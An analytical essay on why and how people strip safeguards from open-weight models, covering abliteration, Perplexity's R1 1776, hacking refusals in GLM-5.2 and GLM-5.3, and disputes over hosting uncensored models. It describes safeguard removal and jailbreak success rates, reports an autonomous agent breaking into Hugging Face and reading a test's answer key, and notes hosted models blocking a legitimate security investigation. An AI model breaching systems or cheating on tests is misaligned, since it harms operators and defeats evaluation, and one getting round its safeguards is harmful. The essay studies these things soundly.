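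Application developers, as opposed to website visitors, seem to care most about convenience. Of the GitHub projects that 10a Labs examined, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of these projects began growing before the automated tool existed, so the later surge in new models can't have started that growth.

### One removal for many subjects

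Fine-tuning, like abliteration, usually removes refusals on many subjects at once. People who prepare the training data often filter out refusals by searching for stock apologies, which are much the same whether the user asked for malware or a love scene.

Lin and colleagues tested uncensored and ordinary models on five requests in each of 11 categories. The table shows the share of requests the models answered.

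| Type of request | Ordinary models | Uncensored models |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 30% | 89% |
| Political campaigning | 22% | 81% |
| Economic harm | 21% | 80% |
| Fraud and deception | 25% | 79% |
| Illegal activity | 24% | 77% |
| Privacy violation | 32% | 76% |
| Physical harm | 22% | 68% |
| Child abuse | 21% | 66% |
| Hate, insults and violence | 19% | 53% |
| Tailored financial advice | 23% | 53% |
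| Adult content | 15% | 40% |

Uncensored models answered more requests in every category, but the increase was smallest for adult content. Sexual material was one of the main purposes that uploaders declared, so if user demand had determined which refusals people removed, adult content should have shown one of the largest increases. Instead, the models answered far more requests for malware than before. They also answered more requests about child abuse than about adult content, though AI Dungeon and Civitai had both kept their restrictions on sexual material about children while being lenient about much else.

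Several factors unrelated to demand could have lowered the adult figure. It was based on only five requests, which may have been unusually extreme. The test looked for phrases, so it might have counted a story in which a character apologises as a refusal. The sample of models also didn't give extra weight to those made for role-play, which might have done better. A shared mechanism explains why the malware and fraud figures rose so much when few uploaders mentioned them, which these other factors don't explain.

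The removal isn't perfectly uniform. Sokhansanj found that modified models went from almost no compliance to over 75% on fraud and other harmful instructions, but changed least on prompts that invited biased answers. He suggests that the people who assemble training data don't make bias a priority. The other study's low figure for hateful content and the small number of models that advertise such content both fit this explanation. Demand may somewhat influence what a fine-tune learns to do well, even where it has little influence on which refusals disappear.

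### From release to removal

Because the automated tool needs only minutes, the delay between a model's release and its first uncensored version now depends mainly on how soon someone runs it. One account in the 10a Labs survey used the tool on 72 model families in 79 days, or almost one a day. At that rate, the account's owner probably isn't waiting for users to complain about each model.

It is harder to establish exactly how long after a model's release someone first removed its refusals. All three counts report new models by month or quarter, so they can't distinguish a removal that took two days from one that took three weeks. For Llama 2, they show only that output rose in the months after July 2023. Hugging Face records the day an uploader creates a repository, but the uploader may do that before adding any files. The first altered version of Llama 2, or of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss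 from 2025, may also no longer be available.

How long a safeguard lasts can also depend on which safeguard it is. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026). *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company Interpretic AI published a version without the model's political censorship on 31 October, 78 days later. Interpretic AI had first measured how often the model censored political answers in Chinese. This project was more specialised than suppressing refusals with a ready-made tool, so the 78-day gap is weak evidence of how long ordinary refusals lasted.

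### Why people modify Phi less

Microsoft's Phi models are a possible exception to the rule that people uncensor whatever is available. Phi's share of the uncensored repositories that Sokhansanj dated fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterward, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Meanwhile, Qwen's share rose from 16.6% to 32.1% and Gemma's from 4.2% to 11.9%.

Sokhansanj thinks people may have found Phi's safeguards difficult to remove, perhaps because training for reasoning embedded them more deeply. If so, a developer can discourage removal by technical means. But Alibaba also trained Qwen3 for reasoning, and Sokhansanj counted 429 uncensored versions of it. Somebody with a reason to modify Phi can also do so, since at least one company adapted a small Phi model for offensive cybersecurity and, according to Lin and colleagues, used it in a commercial product.

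Lack of interest seems a likelier explanation. Microsoft trained Phi heavily on synthetic, textbook-like material, which helps with answering school questions much more than with writing erotica or horror. Removing refusals wouldn't add what the training data lacked, and role-players could choose from plenty of models that wrote better. Phi's share could also have fallen without a drop in the number of Phi models, because Qwen and Gemma were growing so quickly. Phi's share of uncensored models should be compared with its share of all fine-tunes. If people rarely fine-tune Phi for any purpose, that would be enough to explain why it has few uncensored versions.

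## DeepSeek R1: removing political restrictions alone

Abliteration and most uncensoring fine-tunes remove refusals on many subjects at once, so they reveal little about which refusals people minded. In February 2025 Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine, targeted a narrower set of refusals. It retrained R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions about Chinese politics, and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity clearly wanted to remove this restriction, but it is harder to establish how many other people did.

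### What R1 refused

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and complaints began almost at once. On 27 January, Meyer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that the chatbot came with Chinese censorship built in. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster published test questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time in Chinese, while the American models refused less than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some Chinese models invented answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo,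 the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version and found that it skipped this step in 96% of its refusals. DeepSeek had made this version by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3, which did not refuse questions on the same political topics, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training. The model still contained the information, and could describe the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 in detail when the researchers prompted it differently.

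Chinese law gave DeepSeek good reason to train R1 this way. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must also pass a security assessment before offering these services to the public. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals, but the one Chinese model they tested that predates the rules refused only 10% of the time. The rules exempt developers that don't serve the public in mainland China, but DeepSeek did serve users there and probably saw little reason to train a separate version for foreigners.

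*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but those from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. The reason is unclear, since Perplexity found heavy restrictions in the weights it downloaded. If Amazon's setup caused the difference, some customers could have avoided the restrictions by switching hosts, without anyone modifying the model.

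### How Perplexity retrained it

Perplexity released R1 1776, named for the year of American independence, on 18 February, about a month after R1. fdaudens, who announced it on Hugging Face that day, called it Perplexity's first open-weight model. According to eWeek, Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". Perplexity also had a commercial reason to modify R1, because it sold access to the resulting model through its own service.

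*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article in a newsletter for AI developers, outlines the method. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise questions about them in several languages. It used the classifier to select 40,000 prompts, paired each with a factual answer that included reasoning, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. Perplexity did not disclose where the answers came from. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the prompts as coming from users, which is some evidence that people ask such questions, but we can't tell how often without the total number of prompts.

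Perplexity's approach took far more work than abliteration, which requires no new answers to train on. But abliteration would also have weakened refusals about malware and weapons, which a company selling a search service might not want. Perplexity's choice suggests that people usually remove refusals in bulk because it takes less work, and that somebody with money and a reason to be selective can remove only some of them.

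Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 sensitive prompts, with people and language models judging whether it evaded the question or censored its answer. The judges found censorship in about 85% of the original R1's answers, 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and none of R1 1776's or GPT-4o's. The original R1's 85% is much higher than Pan and Xu's 36%, probably because Perplexity chose topics it already knew to be censored and counted evasive answers as well as refusals.

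By Perplexity's account, the retraining did little harm to R1's general abilities. R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of R1 on three standard tests and about one point lower on a fourth, a set of competition mathematics problems. Perplexity reports on the model's page, *R1 1776*, that mathematics and reasoning remained intact, but it gives no results for refusals on other subjects.

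### Restrictions that came back

Rager and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with a program that searches for topics a model refuses, which can find refusals that a fixed list of questions would miss. At full precision, the model refused none of the political topics they checked. A compressed copy, which stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, refused ten groups of those topics in both English and Chinese. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, its reply was an apology and a refusal to answer.

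Perplexity's paying customers had the same problem. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed version but had been running the compressed one in its own service. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April, seven weeks after the launch.

Compression had little effect on the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues tested. But Perplexity's fine-tuning may have changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid part of the change. Rounding similarly erased much of the edit in some parts of an abliterated Nvidia model that Ko (2026) examined in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*.

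It remains uncertain whether R1 1776 kept R1's other safeguards. The compressed copy still refused requests about weapons, fraud and sexual content, but it had also regained its political refusals, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the uncompressed model. In March 2025, Microsoft retrained R1 to make *MAI-DS-R1*, using about 350,000 examples covering topics with reported biases and another 110,000 examples of safe behaviour and appropriate refusals. On 320 harmful requests, *MAI-DS-R1* produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776, but Microsoft's summary does not establish whether R1 1776 did worse than R1.

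Microsoft also tested the models on 3,300 previously blocked prompts in 11 languages. Its own model answered 99.3% of them and R1 1776 did equally well, though Microsoft rated R1 1776's answers as less relevant. R1 1776 had also become significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese, which Perplexity's published tests had not shown. Microsoft had an interest in making its own model look better, but it reported a tie on the main measure, the share of prompts answered.

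### Willing and accurate

A model that answers every political question can still repeat Beijing's position. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared two models with their abliterated versions, using pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan and the events of 1989. Abliteration removed every refusal about 1989 from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and raised its score by 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). But the altered model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China and used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989.

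The Nvidia model had a similar bias, though its developer is American. It agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 when Ko asked in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, but 0.06 for the same sentence in Traditional characters, which Taiwan uses. Abliteration barely changed the model's scores. Training data is a likely cause, since Simplified Chinese web pages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional ones. Waight and Yang (2026) likewise argue that governments can influence AI systems they don't regulate by shaping the media that developers train them on.

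Four sentences of instructions moved the abliterated Qwen model almost all the way to Taipei's position. This takes far fewer resources than retraining, but a model this easy to steer could presumably be steered to the opposite position just as easily.

Refusals may be a less useful measure of political restriction in newer models. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four generations of Qwen models that can interpret pictures. With each generation, outright refusals fell and answers that advanced the government's account became more common. The models also differed in size and design, so Alibaba may not have intended the change. Unlike a refusal, which users can notice, a fluent official answer gives them no reason to look elsewhere.

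Perplexity's method should work better than abliteration here because it trained R1 on new answers instead of only suppressing refusals. But Perplexity tested for evasion and censorship, not for whether the answers were true, and Rager and colleagues also looked for refusals. There is therefore much stronger evidence that R1 1776 became willing to discuss Chinese politics than that it became accurate.

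### Likes and downloads

By July 2025, less than five months after its release, R1 1776 had 2,167 likes, second only to the unmodified Mistral 7B in Lin and colleagues' census of uncensored models. Models in the census averaged seven likes.

R1 1776 was not among the ten most downloaded models. The tenth had about 2.6 million downloads, while the page for R1 1776 recorded 57,030 in a single month. At that rate, it would take almost four years to reach the same total. One obvious reason is its size. With 671 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the full model takes up more than 1.3 terabytes, so hardly anyone could have run it at home. Some people surely used it through Perplexity's service instead, which Hugging Face's figures would not include.

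Many people probably left likes because they approved of what Perplexity had done. In *Thank you, Perplexity*, a discussion in English and Chinese on the model's page, a user called tozp wrote that censorship had made them reluctant to use DeepSeek. This is direct evidence of demand, but from only one person. Others accused Perplexity of replacing one bias with another, demanded its training data, or asked whether the model would be as frank about sensitive subjects in America and Europe. Most of the argument was about politics. On another forum, brucethemoose thought Perplexity had done a better job than the makers of some abliterated models, which were "pretty dumbed down".

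Microsoft's version had only 284 downloads in the month shown on its page. The two figures may cover different months, and Microsoft also published a compressed version separately. But a two-hundredfold gap is hard to explain by quality, because Microsoft's tests favoured its own model. Perplexity had released its version first, given it a provocative name and publicised it widely.

Other evidence suggests that most users of DeepSeek's models didn't mind the political restrictions much. On OpenRouter they used the models mainly for role-play, where questions about Taiwan seldom arise. Lin and colleagues identified ten purposes in uploaders' descriptions, none of them political. Perplexity's need for a model it could sell explains R1 1776 better than pressure from the community does.

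### Later selective removals

Few people have followed Perplexity's example. Chinese models underlie 38% of the uncensored repositories in 10a Labs' survey, but mainly because Qwen is so widely used. Most of the people who made these uncensored versions set out to remove refusals in general. No census counts political removals separately. The known examples come mostly from companies and researchers. They include Microsoft's model, Interpretic AI's version of Qwen, and a version of R1 that the company Multiverse cut to less than half its size. According to Feedbagel's *Researchers Modify DeepSeek R1 AI Model to Remove Censorship and Reduce Size*, Multiverse tested its version on only about 25 sensitive questions. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes adjusting another Qwen model to answer political questions it had refused.

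This scarcity doesn't prove that demand is low, because someone who wants to ask about 1989 can use an ordinary abliterated model, as Ko's results show. They don't need a version that still refuses to discuss malware. A selective version mainly suits a business that wants to keep the other safeguards.

A selective removal also lasts only as long as people keep using that version of the model. China Media Project (2025) reports that the next version of V3, which DeepSeek released a few weeks after R1 1776, was more evasive on sensitive questions than the original V3. The project suggests that DeepSeek had come under more pressure because local governments in China were adopting its models.

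### Censorship or safeguard

Many people would object to calling R1's political restrictions a safeguard. Pan and Xu define censorship as content restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out, which fits R1 well. Lawfare describes China's system as "censorship by design". On this view, R1 1776 doesn't belong in the same history as models that will write malware, because refusing to discuss Tiananmen protects a government from criticism rather than people from harm.

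The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on whose account of harm one accepts. Yang and colleagues mention ChineseSafe, a Chinese benchmark of 205,000 items that treats political content as a safety category. Developers also use much the same training methods for both kinds of refusal. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) had to test models separately on factual claims critical of China to find out whether caution or censorship explained Chinese models' refusals of political requests. Censorship explained part of the result for two Chinese developers.

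Models from outside China also refuse political requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) covers ten commercial models, tested through Google's and Microsoft's services. They were more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of repressive governments as criticism of other governments. The ten include models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (Fortune, 2026). China's rules can't directly explain those refusals, though the effect on a user who wants to criticise a repressive government is similar.

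The same argument came up in the earlier cases. Users called the filtering of Stable Diffusion 2.0 censorship, and people use "uncensored" to describe models for erotic fiction, hacking and political discussion alike. A government's demand for a restriction isn't enough to make it censorship either, since laws against sexual images of children also require companies to restrict content, and few people call that censorship in the same sense. It seems better to ask whom a restriction protects. By that test, R1's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is much harder to defend as a safeguard than its refusal to help with fraud.

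How a restriction is described also affects who is willing to remove it. Perplexity faced little legal risk outside China and could present its work as a defence of free inquiry, so it put its own name on the model and advertised it. A company that removed only the refusals about fraud would have found this much harder, even if more users had asked for that change.

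## Cybersecurity refusals: demand from defenders and attackers

Attackers and defenders often ask an AI model the same questions, such as what a piece of malware does or whether a particular flaw can be exploited, so a refusal that stops one group tends to stop the other. Only defenders can easily complain in public. Criminals leave little evidence of what they want beyond the services they buy and sell. By the summer of 2026, both groups had fewer refusals to remove, because the strongest open models refused little security work even before anyone modified them.

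### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Its log contained more than 17,000 events, and the company's security team wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack, find out which credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models. The team had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

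The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days such work usually takes. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in a newsletter for AI developers, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and the intruder as OpenAI's models. The OpenAI models had used the break-in to read the answer key to a test of hacking ability. No criminal was involved, so the incident is evidence only of what defenders want.

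Hugging Face's account is unusually good evidence of that, because the company had an urgent and plainly legitimate job to do and recorded what happened when it tried. But one incident can't show how often this happens, and Hugging Face earns its money from open models, so the story suited its business. Still, its conclusion was modest. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

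David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, went further. He wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handled, Fortune (2026) reported. But a month earlier, the administration had used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's safeguards around hacking. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. American developers therefore risked more by refusing too little, which could lose them the right to distribute a model, than by refusing too much, which lost them some annoyed customers, so they will probably refuse more than defenders would like.

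Hugging Face's team used Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, much as role-players on OpenRouter used DeepSeek's, and didn't need to remove anything from it. This demand would therefore not show up in a count of uncensored models, although 10a Labs found many security tools among the GitHub projects that rely on such models.

Smaller organisations may need altered models more than larger ones do. In the comments on Hugging Face's report, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be enough for a company without expensive servers. Another replied that four small AI workstations could run GLM-5.2 at a reasonable price. A team that can't afford those has to use a smaller model, which may well refuse more. An abliterated copy would be an obvious choice for such a team.

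### What criminals have bought and built

*Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study of the criminal market, examined 212 malicious services based on language models. Some ran on uncensored open models. Others sent their customers' requests to commercial models, wrapped in wording designed to get past the refusals, and the study recovered 182 such prompts. So even then, people who sold hacking help did not depend on anyone altering a model.

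Later evidence comes mainly from what sellers and uploaders advertise. In the 2025 census of uncensored models, hacking was advertised far less often than sexual role-play, both on commercial sites and in uploaders' descriptions. The census probably understates criminal demand, since someone planning fraud gains nothing by saying so in a model's description. It also includes security testers, who might use the word "hacking" for legitimate work.

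Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals can gain more from an open model than a few extra answers. Organised cybercrime relies on brokers who sell access to hacked networks, on payment services and on markets for attack tools, and no single task limits most of it. Saxe thinks a private AI agent could change it by helping with many tasks in turn while its operator checks on it now and then. Anthropic has already documented attackers who worked this way, including in an espionage campaign.

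If Saxe is right, a criminal would prefer an open model even if hosted models refused nothing, because nobody else can see what the open model is doing. Hugging Face's investigators valued the same privacy for a legitimate reason, but they tried hosted models first, so their choice of GLM-5.2 is clearer evidence about refusals. For most users of open models, honest or not, nobody knows what they tried before.

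### What GLM-5.2 refused

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, both in general and at hacking. The table shows GLM-5.2's results on two tests of hacking ability. ExploitBench gives a model a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. CTF-Archive consists of difficult hacking puzzles.

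| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was clearly behind the best closed models. However, CAISI had arranged to test the closed models without their outer safeguards, such as classifiers that block risky requests, to measure their maximum capabilities. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.2 and get the same scores CAISI did.

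CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute reached much the same result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Price was another concern for the security researchers worried about GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much to run as its American rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

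GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading common defences. Published jailbreaks didn't help much and often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build an attack step by step over as many as 300 turns.

The difference seems to depend on how openly a request states its purpose. CAISI chose requests with a stated bad purpose because so much security work has both good and bad uses, whereas the exploit tasks stated no such purpose. Refusing requests based on their stated purpose suits defenders, who rarely have a criminal motive to state, but it does little to stop an attacker who knows to leave the motive out.

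There was therefore little in GLM-5.2 for either group to remove. An abliterated version would save careless criminals some rewording of their requests. It might also help professional testers, who sometimes have to write convincing phishing emails for exercises their clients have approved. The original model already complied every time in CAISI's test when asked to build exploits, the ability that worried governments most.

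### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai thought the model was capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, it gave access only to selected security partners.

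According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai described systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai meant these protections to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised testing. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who runs GLM-5.3 at home can leave out the rest, as users could with Stable Diffusion's image filter.

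After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The delay may have given Z.ai's partners time to find and fix some flaws before everyone else got the model. Two weeks is short for that, since many organisations take longer just to install an available patch.

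Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 a month after the weights came out. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They called GLM-5.3 a model "released without meaningful safeguards", but accepted that defenders could benefit from it too.

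*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12%, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. On this test, an open model had nearly caught up with it in under five months.

In a separate set of tests, the researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals, and it then complied with every harmful request. Simple techniques had already worked at least 64% of the time, but on different requests, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the effect of removal. Still, if simple techniques worked that often, removal can't have added very much for a moderately persistent attacker. It would make more difference to someone who doesn't know the techniques or won't try more than once.

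Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells restricted access to its own models, so it had an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 was both powerful and badly protected. Other sources support the claim that it was powerful. In an assessment cited by Fasano and colleagues, the US government called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen so far from an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

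It is harder to confirm that the safeguards are weak. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to published jailbreaks only two months earlier, and it would be odd for Z.ai to have weakened its refusals in a release it had delayed to strengthen them. More likely, the tests measured different things. CAISI used single, openly malicious requests, which GLM-5.2 was good at refusing, while Anthropic simulated attackers at work.

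So far there is little sign that criminals have used GLM-5.3 to do serious damage. On 6 October, more than a month after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It weakens the case only slightly, because victims often take months to discover a break-in, and investigators may have no way to tell which model the attacker ran. When Hugging Face published its report on the break-in to its own systems, it could not name the model used.

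### The dispute over hosting

People altered GLM-5.3 anyway. By early October, about five weeks after the weights came out, Hugging Face was already taking down an abliterated version whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The refusals therefore lasted at most about five weeks, and someone using an automated tool could easily have removed them within a day or two.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Yet in July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The uploader of the deleted model still had several others there in November, including a second abliterated GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader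 claimed that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests.

Another uploader openly offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware and keyloggers. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the rest.

The policy is difficult to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for. The same abliterated model can write a horror story, explain a virus to a student or help an extortionist, and often only the title and description indicate which use the uploader intended. An uploader can therefore satisfy a moderator by deleting a few words from them. Civitai had the same problem with models of real people.

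Uploaders may also use those words partly to attract attention. GLM-5.3 refused so little that an abliterated copy can't differ much from the original for most security work, but "unrestricted" in a title makes it sound like a different product. These uploads are weak evidence that users had complained about GLM-5.3's refusals, since they could just as easily come from people who run a ready-made tool on every notable release.

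Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops such a tool and calls the safeguards it removes "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the dispute, he also maintains that most of the demand is for legitimate research. He may be right, since hobbyists, writers and security testers surely outnumber professional criminals. But download records don't identify anyone's purpose, and the tool's developer is hardly neutral. The proportion also matters less than it would for erotic fiction, because a few capable attackers can do great harm.

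Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He concedes that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone on a popular site. He also accepts that the models are valuable to professionals who investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, particularly since nobody can recall a model after its release.

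Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers behind the 2024 finding that made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi would like researchers to look for something between a model that its developer controls completely and one with almost no restrictions, so that people could adapt a model without discarding every safeguard. Perplexity's work on R1 suggests that this is possible for someone with money and a narrow aim. It would be harder for hacking, because an honest tester and a thief may need exactly the same answer.

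Hugging Face may become stricter for commercial reasons. Stokel-Walker considers the question more pressing since Nvidia bought the company. A large chipmaker has more to lose from a ransomware scandal than an independent hub did, and pressure from payment companies has already quickly changed what another hub, Civitai, accepts. There is no sign yet of a general removal.

### Access for vetted defenders

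If defenders and attackers need the same answers, a developer can try to check who is asking. Anthropic took this approach on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which trusted defenders could use but the public could not. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the model together with Project Glasswing, an effort to use it to secure the world's most critical software.

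OpenAI also restricts its most capable hacking models to registered organisations. In June it made one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, both more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI may have decided that its approved customers were still getting too many refusals, though it was also competing with Anthropic for them. It could relax the rules for this group without relaxing them for all ChatGPT users.

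Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is the best evidence that vetted access meets a real need. Approved defenders evidently used the model heavily. But the figure comes from the company that runs the programme, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed. Axios points out that human researchers could have found many of them without such a model. Fixing flaws may be harder than finding them in equipment such as old security cameras and building controls, which owners rarely patch. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that cheap AI hacking tools will affect this kind of equipment most.

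The figure also doesn't cover defenders outside the programme. Three months after Glasswing began, Hugging Face had requests blocked in the middle of an investigation. It says it was using the models through their ordinary commercial service. Advance approval might have prevented this, but a company that doesn't expect an attack has little reason to apply, and it can't wait for approval while an intruder is in its network. SANS, which trains security professionals, tells them to have an open model tested beforehand as a fallback instead of relying on an exception process.

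Z.ai made a related argument when it launched GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it wanted open-source developers and smaller security teams to have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving a few closed-model companies in control of them. This criticism is fair, since a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is less likely than a bank to be on an approved list. The argument also served Z.ai's interests, and the company kept its own approved list for two weeks.

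Vetting could gradually change who uses altered models, too. A tester with approved access to GPT-5.5-Cyber has little need for an abliterated model. If the programmes grow, the people who still download models advertised for hacking should increasingly be those who can't get approval, including criminals, or who would rather not identify themselves. Weidmann's claim about legitimate demand would then become less plausible, even if it is correct today.

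Some defenders would stay with open models no matter how generous the approval programmes for hosted models became, because an investigator who uses a hosted model has to send the intruder's files to another company. Those files sometimes include working passwords. Hugging Face counted keeping this material in-house as a benefit in its own right.

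## Biological-weapons safeguards: few users ask for their removal

Attackers and defenders both wanted fewer cybersecurity refusals, but hardly anyone openly wants a model that will help with biological weapons. If demand alone decided which safeguards people removed, biological-weapons safeguards should last longest. Training-data filtering has held up fairly well, but trained refusals have not. Hobbyists have probably weakened refusals about biological weapons in thousands of models without intending to, because the usual methods suppress refusals on many subjects at once.

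### Signs of demand

Lin and colleagues sorted uncensored models by ten purposes that uploaders declared, none of which was biological weapons. 10a Labs does not name biological weapons as a category of use for GitHub projects either. It classed 411 of the 1,643 projects as explicitly malicious, but describes these in terms of hacking, fraud, malware and content that depends on missing safeguards.

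The censuses are weak evidence of low demand, because they could only find purposes that people advertise. Lin and colleagues built their ten groups from 61 tags that uploaders had attached to models, and someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to tag a model for it. Their search of three underground forums is a little more informative, since people there discuss crimes fairly openly. They found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. But most crime on such forums is for profit, so someone with a political motive might never appear there.

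Some politicians are worried anyway. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models. According to the radio station WYSU (2026), one of them, Andy Ogles, said that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction". His remark is not evidence that users want these safeguards removed.

### Ordinary medical and biology questions

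Many more people want ordinary medical and biological information, and refusals block some of that too. *RefusalBench* found that models refuse some legitimate research requests. Lin and colleagues think developers made uncensored models for medical advice, coding and hacking because questions on these subjects often trigger refusals. Some developers of the medical models may just have wanted a model that knew more medicine.

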